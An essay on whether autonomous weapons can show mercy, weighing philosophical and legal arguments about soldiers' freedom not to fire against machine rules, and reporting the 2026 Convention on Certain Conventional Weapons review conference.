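The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote *On Mercy* for the young emperor Nero. He described mercy as leniency in someone who has the power to punish, and distinguished it from pity, which he considered a weakness. Mercy in his sense is a judgement based on what is fair and good rather than on a legal formula.

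Martha Nussbaum's essay *Equity and Mercy* (1993) connects this with Aristotle's idea of equity. Aristotle observed that laws are general and some cases will not fit them, so a good judge corrects the law where its wording goes wrong. Nussbaum's merciful judge also pays close attention to a person's circumstances before deciding how severely to treat him.

Seneca and Nussbaum were writing mainly about punishment, and an enemy soldier who is bathing may have done nothing to deserve it. But their account explains what is missing from the order, which has the drone check only whether the man is bathing. The drone would therefore spare a bather who was directing artillery by radio and kill his harmless comrade who had just got dressed.

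The commander may still have acted mercifully. If he wrote the order because he did not want men to die in their baths, he valued their lives enough to accept some disadvantage to his own side. Governments do something similar when they grant amnesty to a whole class of prisoners without considering each one. The drone shows no more mercy than the guard who unlocks the cells. If the commander wrote the order only to impress foreign journalists, the bather would still live, but the order would not be an act of mercy.

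Heyns argues against deciding such matters in advance. Many lawyers think a mandatory death penalty violates the right to life, because a judge should consider each case and a legislature should not rule in a general law that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. Heyns argues that programming an autonomous weapon similarly means deciding to kill people on the basis of hypothetical scenarios.

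This comparison is persuasive only about killing. A law that forbids courts to execute children is also a decision made in advance and in general terms, but it does the children no wrong. Heyns's objection therefore applies to an order to attack every spotter, but not to an exception that protects children.

Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a machine that imitated human restraint would weaken their argument, because such a machine would no longer use all the force the law permits. They are less sure how it would affect their point about choice, since a program would determine the restraint too. They also warn that a machine that copied soldiers closely might copy their fear and hatred.

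The value of being spared is separate from the value of the soldier's choice. The bather wants to live, and a soldier's pity, a rule or a jammed gun could each save him. If the soldier's choice has value of its own, it has that value even when he decides to kill, as Graves's sergeant did, though he was as free as Graves not to fire. Someone who cares mainly about the lives should accept a machine if it spares more people than a human operator would. Someone who still insists on a human operator must think that keeping the choice justifies losing some of those lives.

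### A machine that spares people at random

To test how much the choice not to fire is worth, suppose soldiers and three machines each meet 1,000 lawful targets, 30 of whom are bathing. All three machines identify their targets perfectly, and one of them has a one-in-twenty chance of sparing each target.

| Who or what attacks | People spared | Could the outcome still change at the last moment? | Does anyone decide about this particular person? |
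|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers who may refuse | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Machine that attacks every lawful target | 0 | No | No |
| Machine with a rule against attacking bathers | 30 | No | No |
| Machine that spares one target in twenty at random | 50 on average | Yes | No |

A target who only wants to live should prefer the random machine. It also meets several of the conditions Shany and Shereshevsky describe. The outcome stays open until the last moment, the target can hope, and the machine does not use all the force the law allows. Yet it seems to treat people with no more respect than the machine that attacks everyone. So an open outcome is not enough, and their argument must depend on a person making the decision.

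The difficulty is greater when a soldier acts on a whim. Suppose he tosses a coin and lets his target go if it lands heads. Shany and Shereshevsky accept whim as a reason for not shooting, so this soldier has used the freedom they want to protect. But his target had only a chance of living, just as with the random machine. They could answer that the soldier, unlike the machine, was free to ignore the coin and must live with what he did. That difference is real, but it concerns the soldier and gives the target little reason to prefer him to the machine. This suggests that the argument from choice mainly protects the dignity of the person who shoots.

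A target might even object that the soldier's discretion is arbitrary. Heyns considers the view that computers are the surest way to avoid arbitrary killing, because they apply one standard to everybody. Whether the German at Anzio lived depended on which man Viner asked, not on anything about the German himself. Heyns replies that situations in war hardly ever repeat, so a machine's consistency may be too crude. He adds that consistency is not a virtue in itself, since a genocide can be consistent. These are good arguments against a crude rule, but they do not show that a soldier's mood is better than a careful rule.

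### When saving civilians outweighs the choice

Shany and Shereshevsky do not treat the freedom to refuse as absolute. They accept that their argument could be outweighed if autonomous weapons performed far better than soldiers and greatly reduced the suffering in war. They do not say how large the gain would have to be.

Suppose soldiers in a campaign would kill 1,000 enemy fighters, spare another 10, and kill 100 civilians through error or cruelty. If machines would kill all 1,010 fighters but only 60 civilians, using them would save 40 civilians, but 10 more fighters would die. Heller would choose the machines, and any other choice would be hard to explain to the families of those 40 civilians. If the machines would instead kill 98 civilians, using them would save only two civilians and 10 more fighters would still die, so even someone who counted only lives might prefer the soldiers.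 Heller also has reason to count the fighters, because he writes that disabling an enemy is always better than killing him, although the law does not require it.

An operator who can only cancel attacks might achieve most of both benefits. If he spared the same 10 fighters and the machine still killed only 60 civilians, nobody would have to choose between sparing fighters and reducing civilian deaths. The choice is harder when no operator can supervise the weapon, because the enemy is jamming the radio link or the fighting is too fast. Under Shany and Shereshevsky's rule, a weapon that lost contact with its operator would have to hold fire unless the expected gain was large enough to justify an exception. They suggest that a state should argue for any such exception when it reviews the legality of a new weapon.

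### What states have agreed

No rule of the law of war expressly requires a person to control each attack. Shany and Shereshevsky think that law's general principle of humanity could support such a requirement, but they note that important states rejected the ICRC's attempt in 2009 to derive a duty from the same principle. They find more support in human rights law. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, to which both Heyns and Shany had belonged, said in a comment on the right to life that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions. It said states should not put them into operation without establishing that their use is lawful, but it did not call them illegal. Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer states to agree on a new rule.

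States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one, the interaction between people and machines at various stages of a weapon's life should ensure that its use complies with international law. Another requires accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command. Neither principle protects the freedom to spare a lawful target, because a weapon that attacked every lawful target could satisfy both, provided a commander was accountable for it.

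The Red Cross has raised the freedom not to fire directly with states. In its 2021 position, which Heller quotes, it objects that autonomous weapons remove "the possibility for restraint", because people may decide not to use force even when it would be lawful.

The treaty's parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Before it began, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and decisions under the treaty require consensus. Russia's procedural objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled, and the last session ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer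 Robots'* (2026).

The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to produce an international instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop". The experts may recommend that the instrument be binding, but states have not committed to that. In *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the agreement a "significant achievement" and says a binding treaty is still possible. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and reminded states that in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee the month before, 163 of them had backed a call for negotiations. The Stop Killer Robots campaign called the mandate "watered-down".

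According to Yeni Şafak, the conference's president said the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate. If the experts ask only whether a weapon can comply with that law, they will have little reason to discuss lawful shots that soldiers choose not to take.

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under such a ban, no machine could lawfully pick out the man in the bath and kill him without a person's decision. But the ban might still allow a drone to attack tanks by itself, depending on how the treaty defined a weapon that targets people. Such a drone would warn the crews first, as the British pilots did in 1991, only if somebody had programmed it to.
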